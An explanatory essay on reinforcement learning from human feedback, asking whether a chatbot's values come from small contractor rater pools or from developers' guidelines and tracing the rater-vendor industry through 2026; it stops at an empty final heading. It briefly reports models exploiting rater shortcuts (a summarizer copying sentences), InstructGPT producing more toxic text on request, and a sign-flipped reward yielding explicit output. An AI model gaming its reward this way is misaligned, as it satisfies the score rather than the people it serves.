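# Small contractor rater pools and whose preferences RLHF encodes

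## How human feedback trains a model, and whose preferences could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to give answers that people judge to be better. Paid raters compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts raters will prefer. Developers use the method for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. It began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train a model named InstructGPT to follow general written instructions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls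 RLHF the foundational technique of current work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) and reports that all the leading labs use it.

The judgments come from particular people, who work for pay under a company's written instructions. Whose preferences the finished model follows depends on how the training works, because values can enter at several points.

### From base model to chatbot

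Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a federal gambling law and a stray "search:" line. Tülu 3, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

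Supervised fine-tuning makes part of this change in behaviour. People write good answers to sample prompts (the text a user types in), and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers and do the rating that followed, and fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

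Writing a good answer is slow, and choosing between two is usually easier, so in the next stage raters compare answers. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

These comparisons train the reward model. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned model itself, replacing the last layer so that the output is a single number, r, for any answer to any prompt. The numbers have to fit the raters' choices, and the link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

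P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, because only the gaps between scores matter, so a score is not an absolute measure of quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that using the formula does not imply that human values really are one number. The formula is a workable way to turn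 clicks into something a computer can maximize.

If six raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.4, whether the other four were careless or had a different idea of what a good answer is.

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score higher. The reward model replaces the raters in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used had no human labels. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting model keeps the chatbot away from text that the reward model scores unreliably.

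The strength of that penalty, written β, also determines how strongly raters' preferences shape the model's answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimal model's odds of giving A rather than B are exactly the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With the gap of 0.4 from above and a β of 0.1, even odds become more than 50 to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, so a 60–40 split among raters can lead the chatbot to choose A over B almost every time.

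Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the chatbot directly to make the answers raters chose more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. DPO assumes the same Bradley–Terry formula and needs the same comparisons, so it leaves open the same question of whose preferences the chatbot learns.

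By 2026, training on human feedback is one part of a longer process. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use AI models to produce many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

### Where someone's values can enter

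Ouyang and colleagues asked "Who are we aligning to?" and identified influences well beyond the raters. The earliest is the text used to train the base model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a base model as a document generator that reflects the biases in its data, and all later training adjusts those leanings. Next, the people who write the example answers show the model what a good reply looks like, including how long and how warm it is and whether it offers an opinion when a user asks for one.

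The choice of prompts also limits which preferences raters can express, because they judge only the answers they are shown. OpenAI drew most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models, and over 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this biased the group toward the company's networks. They also pointed out that customers may want things their own users do not, such as maximizing the time users spend on a platform.

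The developer also writes guidelines on what makes one answer better than another. At OpenAI, researchers wrote them and settled edge cases in a chat room they shared with the raters. The developer chooses the raters too, by picking a vendor, a language and a screening test. Raters use their own judgment where the guidelines leave something open. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, that the reward model combines helpfulness, honesty and tone with the rater's psychology and culture, and even the interface, in one number. For instance, Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so they couldn't record a tie.

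Preferences can also enter through the rule for combining ratings, which always exists even if nobody deliberately chose it. OpenAI had a single rater label most comparisons to save money and pooled the results, so raters who labeled more comparisons had more influence. The 2017 experiments excluded pairs of clips that the rater could not compare.

### What people choose and what they would want

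An older proposal in AI safety was much more ambitious than learning from anyone's ratings. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B even though his decision is box A.

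Yudkowsky meant the extrapolation to account for moral growth as well as facts, so it would leave out a murderous grudge that the person holding it would disown on reflection. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes cohere. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. He also held that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

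A rater's click resembles Fred pointing at box A, but it is less direct because the rater is usually not the person who wanted the answer and must guess from the prompt alone what that person had in mind. Critics therefore see RLHF as giving up the older aim in favour of what was easy to collect. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases this objection on the distinction between "is" and "ought". It argues that a ranking records which output somebody clicked in a specific context, so a model that predicts such clicks has captured a fact about people but not yet a standard of what is good. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that RLHF treats raters' signals as coherent and morally correct. Its objection is not limited to small rater pools, because it holds that even coherent preferences often make societies work badly.

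Some of this criticism is too hard on the engineers. No one has a method for computing an extrapolated volition, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, warns against trying it with the first advanced AI. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Guidelines can also restore a little of the idealization by requiring raters to prefer the true answer to the pleasant one, instead of reporting what they like. But then the developer decides what counts as an improvement on raw liking, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people's own better-informed selves to decide that.

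### Two claims about the source of the values

The technique has no built-in ethics. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes a 2018 statement by Jan Leike and colleagues that the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback. Any values the feedback stages add must therefore come from the people who shape the feedback. There are two serious accounts of who those people are.

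According to the small-pool claim, RLHF encodes the preferences of the few people who did the rating. The reward model's training data contains their choices but not the guidelines they followed. Two answers to a real request can differ in length, warmth, caution and readiness to take a side, and no guidelines can rank all of these for every case. Raters decide the remaining cases by habit, so even one who follows every instruction in good faith can influence the model. In a small pool, each person's habits have a large effect. If OpenAI's 33,000 comparison prompts were spread evenly over 40 people, each person would have judged more than 800. The reward model then extends those habits to prompts that no rater saw, and optimization can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the value judgments in rating may depend on the contractors' identity,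 beliefs, culture and personal history.

According to the guidelines claim, the values come from the developer's instructions, whoever the raters are. Lambert calls the instructions "the spec that actually shapes the labels". A company tells raters what to reward rather than asking what they happen to like. It tests whether they can apply the instructions, answers their questions, and throws out poor-quality batches. OpenAI picked its raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this role "extension", because the raters extend the designers' own judgment about what the outputs should be.

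Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because raters were told to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Some developers now have an AI model compare responses using a written rubric. If this produces much the same chatbot, the human raters can hardly have been the source of its values. Anyone who accepts that the guidelines largely determine a model's values will think the complaint about 40 contractors is misplaced, since 40,000 contractors from every country, working from the same document, would have produced nearly the same model.

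Two experiments could help distinguish the small-pool claim from the guidelines claim. In the first, the guidelines stay the same and the raters change. The model should change if the small-pool claim is right, and hardly change if the guidelines claim is right. In the second, the raters stay the same and the guidelines are rewritten, so the expected results are reversed. The answer may also vary by subject. Guidelines might determine how a chatbot handles a request for medical advice, while its tone on a religious question depends on which raters happened to judge its responses.

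## Who the early raters were and what they were told, 2019–2023

The developers of the first language models trained on human feedback published some facts about their raters, usually in an appendix. Those facts help show whether a model's values come from a few raters' habits or from the guidelines the raters were given. A few raters' habits can dominate a model only if those raters did most of the rating, and guidelines can override those habits only where they tell raters which response to prefer.

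### How OpenAI began to train its raters

OpenAI moved the method from Atari games to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to continue passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They bought the human judgments from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Its software took in a passage with four candidate texts and returned the number of the best one.

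The written instructions were short. For the happy style, raters had to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The researchers added 50 to 100 examples they had labeled themselves. Scale used OpenAI's description to teach the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected questions on which they agreed. It mixed these questions in with the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly at matching the trusted labelers' answers.

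Even so, two raters choosing among four texts picked the same one only 38% of the time for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. Random picking would give 25%, and pairs of researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

The summarizing models learned mainly to copy. The model for Reddit posts copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The instructions counted made-up information against a summary, but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

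Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close this gap between what raters rewarded and what researchers wanted. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", but lacked the time to make all the comparisons themselves, so they hired raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this role extension.

OpenAI recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. In a paid training phase, new raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and the company kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, raters could raise hard cases in a chat room, in office hours or sometimes on a video call. OpenAI fired the lowest performers.

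The guidelines listed six qualities in descending order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no rule for trading one off against another. Raters would learn that "through practice and feedback", so part of the standard existed only in the researchers' feedback on particular cases.

On one set of two-way comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can evidently settle much of the disagreement, though people who confer may just defer to whoever speaks first.

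Stiennon and colleagues thought this procedure suited summaries, where it is fairly clear what counts as good. For tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, they wrote that researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate "gold standard". They said developers should instead hire raters from the groups the technology affects and include those groups in defining good behaviour.

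### InstructGPT's contractors

Customers' prompts to InstructGPT could touch on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who would notice what might harm or offend different groups of people. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they gave candidates from Upwork and Scale AI a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

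The researchers scored candidates' flagging and ranking by how often they matched the researchers' own choices. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on those tasks and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, which the researchers also graded. The final selection was subjective. A candidate who didn't flag a remark that the researchers found offensive lost marks, whether the candidate was careless or lived somewhere nobody minds the remark.

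The raters who passed the test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model too. Those raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign in these figures that the test produced an unusually like-minded team. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the two groups may not have judged the same material.

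Some of the team already knew OpenAI's standards well. Six contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues thank by name appear again in the InstructGPT acknowledgments.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino (four people), 22% Bangladeshi (four) and 17% American (three), with one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. In the survey for the summarization project, which had 21 respondents, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The national makeup may therefore have changed a good deal between the two projects, even though they hired through similar channels, but the samples are too small to be sure.

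The published questions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics or religion, which would be more informative about how someone judges a contested answer.

### What OpenAI told them

OpenAI revised its guidelines as the project went on. Ouyang and colleagues describe the version used in training but do not print it. Its main rule was to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they were "what we really care about".

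OpenAI thus trained InstructGPT under one ranking of values and evaluated it under another. Training for the second ranking would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI worried that it would then refuse innocent ones as well, and thought the right threshold for refusal depended on the product. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, the model it started from. Raters who followed the training rule would have contributed to this even if they hated such text.

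The evaluation guidelines, which OpenAI printed in part, are more detailed. A helpful answer addresses what the user meant and does not assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Raters were told to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They were to choose a more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

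Words like "much" and "slightly" leave raters a lot of discretion. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet the training raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement surely came from haste or from answers of similar quality, but raters can also understand an instruction perfectly and still apply it differently.

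Few of the comparisons had much to do with morals or politics. About 46% of customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Roughly 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model were requests for opinionated content, and 1% were requests for a moral judgment. A rater's religion or party could directly affect few rankings, while a preference for caution or long answers could affect almost any of them.

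### OpenAI's own account of whom it was aligning to

In the section "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the raters, the researchers and the waitlisted customers as influences. They treat the raters' preferences as partly a product of the job, shaped by the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid. They explicitly avoid claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

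The researchers kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with raters who did the work full time. Most comparisons had only one rater, and the researchers recognized that several judgments per comparison would have shown where raters disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to raters from that group. They also suggested training different models for groups with different values, although such models would still affect people outside those groups.

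Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) interpret the same disclosures less favorably in *Structured Like a Language Model*, which draws on psychoanalysis and media theory to treat InstructGPT as the subject of a case history. In their interpretation, OpenAI's researchers pass on their own judgments by selecting and instructing "precarious contractor labour". They note that OpenAI's account of onboarding its raters, with detailed instructions and answers to their questions, could also describe the model.

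OpenAI concedes most of the facts behind this reading in its paper. The word "precarious" is harder to assess. Seventeen of the 19 survey respondents agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, but this is weak evidence about working conditions because the people who gave them the work also ran the survey.

### WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to search the web and answer questions with citations. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI, a labeling company, supplied the rest. The five most active of these 56 contractors provided around half of the data, an average of nearly 2,800 sample answers and comparisons each.

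Most of these contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They passed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Raters followed a seven-step procedure that included judging how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marking how well the sources supported each claim, and rating the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. They did not have to research the facts themselves. The researchers gave them a ranked list of criteria for the verdict, beginning with unsupported information, and encouraged them to use their best judgment.

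Training used only the verdict, so the reward model never learned whether an answer had lost because its source was dubious or because it was hard to follow.

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. The researchers hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

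The researchers recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, after spot-checking work from its general and international pool and judging it to be worse. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. If that share held across all 162,000 comparisons, each of them made an average of about 6,500. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They hired some more workers through Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

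Anthropic's one firm instruction was to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, because lying isn't helpful. Workers still often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of all the early projects, this one fits the small-pool claim best, because the guidelines were thin and a few people did most of the work.

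Later developers wrote down more of the standard they wanted raters to apply. For its Sparrow chatbot (2022), DeepMind divided good behaviour into rules and asked raters about each one separately. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta used separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and collected more than a million comparisons, too many for a small team in a shared chat room. By then, an industry of rater vendors was growing.

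| Project | Rater pool | Recruitment | Guidelines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Number not given | Scale AI | A few lines per task, plus 50–100 examples | 38–46% between raters, choosing from four texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 36 thanked by name | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Six ranked qualities, plus continual feedback | 72% between raters |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 56; five gave half the data | Upwork, Surge AI | Video, detailed manual, seven-step procedure | 73% between raters |
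| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 | Upwork, Scale AI | Detailed; helpfulness first in training | 73% between raters |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 20 gave 80% of the data | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Mostly the workers' own intuitions | 63% between workers and researchers |

The agreement figures are only roughly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where someone was indifferent, while Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person was neutral and the other had a preference. Some pairs of answers are also much harder to choose between than others. In the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85% depending on the rater and the pair.

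An agreement rate like 73% also doesn't show why the other 27% of judgments differed. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single rater's verdict with the majority verdict of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Taking a majority cancels out individual mistakes, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise. But it would also cancel out a minority's considered view, so the figures don't show how much of the disagreement was of each kind.

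### A dispute over rater quality

In an online exchange about RLHF, a critic complained that papers rarely said plainly who the raters were, and described RLHF in practice as mostly Mechanical Turk workers thinking about a problem for a few minutes. A WebGPT author called this inaccurate and said that WebGPT's contractors were generally highly educated, worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that researchers checked by hand, and spent ten minutes on each comparison, with citations to help them. The author associated careless feedback with experiments in which data quality was not the point.

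The critic admitted to having missed the appendices with these details and to having sometimes said seconds instead of minutes, but did not think the details changed much. The critic said that ten minutes is still a few minutes, that many Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees, and that the difference between them and freelancers from Upwork or Scale seemed minor. The WebGPT author said that getting from casual workers and a few seconds' thought to the process they actually used took about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds counting the work on citations.

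The author's argument about WebGPT is stronger than the critic's. But the critic's description does fit Anthropic's assistant, for which lightly vetted Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data, though Anthropic did care about quality.

Both of them were arguing about whether raters judge accurately. Accuracy matters a great deal for questions such as whether a source supports a claim, but less for whose values a model picks up. A degree requirement, a trial and a test of agreement with researchers may all make raters more accurate, but they also make the pool less like the general public.

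### Whether the raters' views reached the model

Two accidents in the 2019 experiments show that RLHF can transmit both raters' habits and developers' rules. The summarizer that copied sentences probably reflected raters' habits. Nobody had told them to reward copying, and the instruction to be accurate does not explain why they preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries.

The other accident was a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward in the training for happy text, so the model learned to write whatever raters would have scored lowest. A second reversal, in the penalty for drifting from ordinary language, kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it had to continue an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered this when the training had finished.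 The raters' scores had evidently passed this instruction on to the model in full, although many of the raters might have scored such text low without it.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a more systematic test for InstructGPT. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and checked how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices they had learned from, so about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing carried over to new raters. The raters who had skipped the screening test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

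Raters' individual quirks explain little of what these reward models learned. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same guidelines, so their shared preferences could have come from OpenAI's instructions or from being young, educated and comfortable in English. People from outside that pool might have ranked the answers differently.

Nakano and colleagues asked a version of WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty of the answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. They listed the base model's training text, the search results, the contractors and the research team itself as possible causes of this skew, but could not say how much each had contributed. This version had learned only by imitating contractors' sample answers, so raters' comparisons cannot have caused the skew. The sample answers may have, but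 nobody had recorded what the contractors themselves thought a wedding looks like.

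## From small teams to rater vendors and paid experts, 2022–2026

While OpenAI was training InstructGPT, its researchers could answer raters' questions in a shared chat room. By 2026, the companies that recruit raters were earning billions of dollars a year, AI models were doing much of the judging, and chatbot users were doing some of it. If the values of early chatbots came from the habits of about 40 people, these changes could have reduced the influence of those habits. Whether they did depends on who the new judges are and what they were chosen for.

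### The Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

The best-known report on the workers behind ChatGPT, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023, in TIME), describes about three dozen people in Kenya who labeled text for OpenAI but did not rate ChatGPT's answers. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder or torture. Three teams labeled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before users saw it. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove such text from training data.

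The workers in this project labeled text to train a hate speech detector. They did not compare chatbot answers, as raters do to train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The two jobs are easy to confuse, perhaps because Sama's team and InstructGPT's were about the same size and worked at around the same time, but InstructGPT's contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI. The Sama labels could hardly have given ChatGPT its tone or opinions, and they are a poor explanation for any traces of African English in its vocabulary.

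A filter still involves value judgments, because someone has to decide where its limits lie. OpenAI chose the categories, but they did not settle every case. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if it began as a rape but later described the victim as responding willingly. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply, and if none came, the worker had to decide alone.

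Perrigo found that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said that its fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. These conditions made the case famous, and they would be just as objectionable if the labels had never influenced ChatGPT.

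### Scale AI and its customers

Scale AI, founded in 2016, became the best-known supplier of human judgments to chatbot developers. It recruited many of its lower-paid workers through a subsidiary, Remotasks, which paid by the task. In August 2023 The Washington Post reported that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks, some labeling images and others editing text for language models. Of 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. People paid this way have good reason to look for shortcuts, and OpenAI's 2019 summarizer had already shown that a model can learn them.

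Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya in March 2024. A vendor can thus remove a whole country from a rater pool for business reasons, and the developer may never consider how this affects the model.

Scale began with "an army of contractors" doing routine labeling and gradually added better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications, according to Metz (2025) in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. By mid-2025 a single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters reporting in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google paid about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024.

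In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Other developers had been giving Scale's workers unreleased products to rate, along with proprietary data, and feared that Meta would learn their plans. Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, prepared to leave. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also began to back away. OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale and told Metz it needed more specialized expertise than Scale could provide.

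Scale's competitors benefited. Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates and other experts, said that demand had tripled overnight. The chief executive of Turing, which started out supplying software engineers, told Reuters that neutrality between AI companies was now "essential" for a vendor. Nobody in these reports asked for raters who were neutral on politics or religion. Customers chose vendors for secrecy and expertise, and had no obvious commercial reason to pay for raters who were a cross-section of the public.

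Scale has since turned toward selling AI applications to businesses and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July 2026 that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still names OpenAI and Google among the labs this team works for, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2025. Perhaps OpenAI and Google kept or resumed some of their work with Scale.

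### The market at the end of 2026

Surge AI, now one of the largest vendors, supplied most of WebGPT's contractors in 2021, when it was a year old. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by July 2025 the company had annual revenue of more than $1 billion and had never taken outside investment. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion and names Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic as customers.

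Mercor has grown even faster. Founded in 2023 as a recruiting company, it now finds professionals to train and test AI models. According to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, said annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*).

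These totals include the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, which Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* puts at 60–70% of what customers pay. When Mercor announced its previous funding round in October 2025, it said its contractors earned an average of more than $85 an hour. That is over 40 times what Sama's workers took home, though the jobs and the local cost of living differ greatly.

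The number of people who sign up with a vendor is a poor guide to the size of the rater pool for any one model. Sacra, a market research firm, estimates that Scale has about 300,000 contractors, though the estimate is undated. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor has a network of more than five million experts whom it pays to train leading AI models. If two thirds of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 went to contractors, they received about $410 million. That averages about $80 per person over six months, or less than one hour's work at Mercor's average rate. Most of the network must therefore do little or no work in any given period.

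Rival developers also use the same vendors. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it plans an office in Asia partly to win Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The same lawyer could judge answers from several competing chatbots. This overlap should make the chatbots more alike if the small-pool claim is right, but it should matter little if the guidelines claim is right, because each developer sends its own instructions.

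Some developers have brought labeling in-house. Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to employ their own labelers to keep data secure. The case for this grew stronger in 2026, when Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a security breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Meta drafted software engineers to label data, and many of them were furious about it (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*). Employees of an AI company probably know its standards better than outside contractors do, but they are also a narrower group than almost any vendor would supply.

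### Experts who write the marking scheme

Vendors now compete for specialists because chatbots have become too good for most people to judge. An untrained rater can tell whether a poem is cheerful but not whether a drug dose is safe or a contract clause is enforceable. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) lists lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates among the people Mercor pays to evaluate answers. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, most of Mercor's workers used to work for law firms, investment banks and similar employers, and some still do.

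Many of these experts write rubrics instead of comparing answers. A rubric is a marking scheme for one prompt. For a question about ending a lease, a lawyer might give 5 points for naming the applicable law and 3 for the correct notice period, and take off 4 for citing a case that does not exist. An AI model then grades each answer against the rubric. An answer that gets the law and the notice period right but invents a case earns 4 of the 8 available points, or 0.5. The developer can use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

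For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. An AI model marks the answers against these criteria. HealthBench measures finished models, but researchers at Scale used the same kind of scoring to train models in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025).

Rubrics give each expert more influence than an early rater had, because a rubric applies to every answer the model tries for that prompt during training, not just one pair. The expert both writes the standard and applies it, which makes the roles of rater and guideline writer less distinct. This is an improvement in one respect, because a second lawyer can read a rubric and object to an item, whereas a rater's click doesn't record reasons. The developer still decides which experts to hire and which prompts they write rubrics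 for.

Expertise is most useful where something other than the expert's opinion can show that an answer is wrong. Two doctors who disagree about a dose can look at trial results, and two programmers who disagree about a piece of code can run it. No such check can settle questions such as whether assisted dying should be legal. Doctors know more than most people about how patients die and what the drugs do, and these facts matter, but a medical degree gives them no special standing to say how much weight a patient's choice should have. Even if every doctor on a panel agreed, the agreement might come from their professional culture.

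Many rubrics mix the two kinds of judgment. When a doctor takes points off an answer for failing to recommend a medical appointment, the deduction reflects both knowledge of the risks and a view about how much risk people may take without professional advice. A patient who cannot afford the appointment might mark the same answer differently. Because the doctor is an expert on the risks, a developer may not notice that the rubric also includes the doctor's view of how much risk is acceptable.

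Some training does not require people to say which of two attempts they prefer. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 for its copies of business software, in which AI agents practise professional tasks. A program can often check whether an agent has filed the right form, although people still choose the tasks and define success.

### Ratings made by other models

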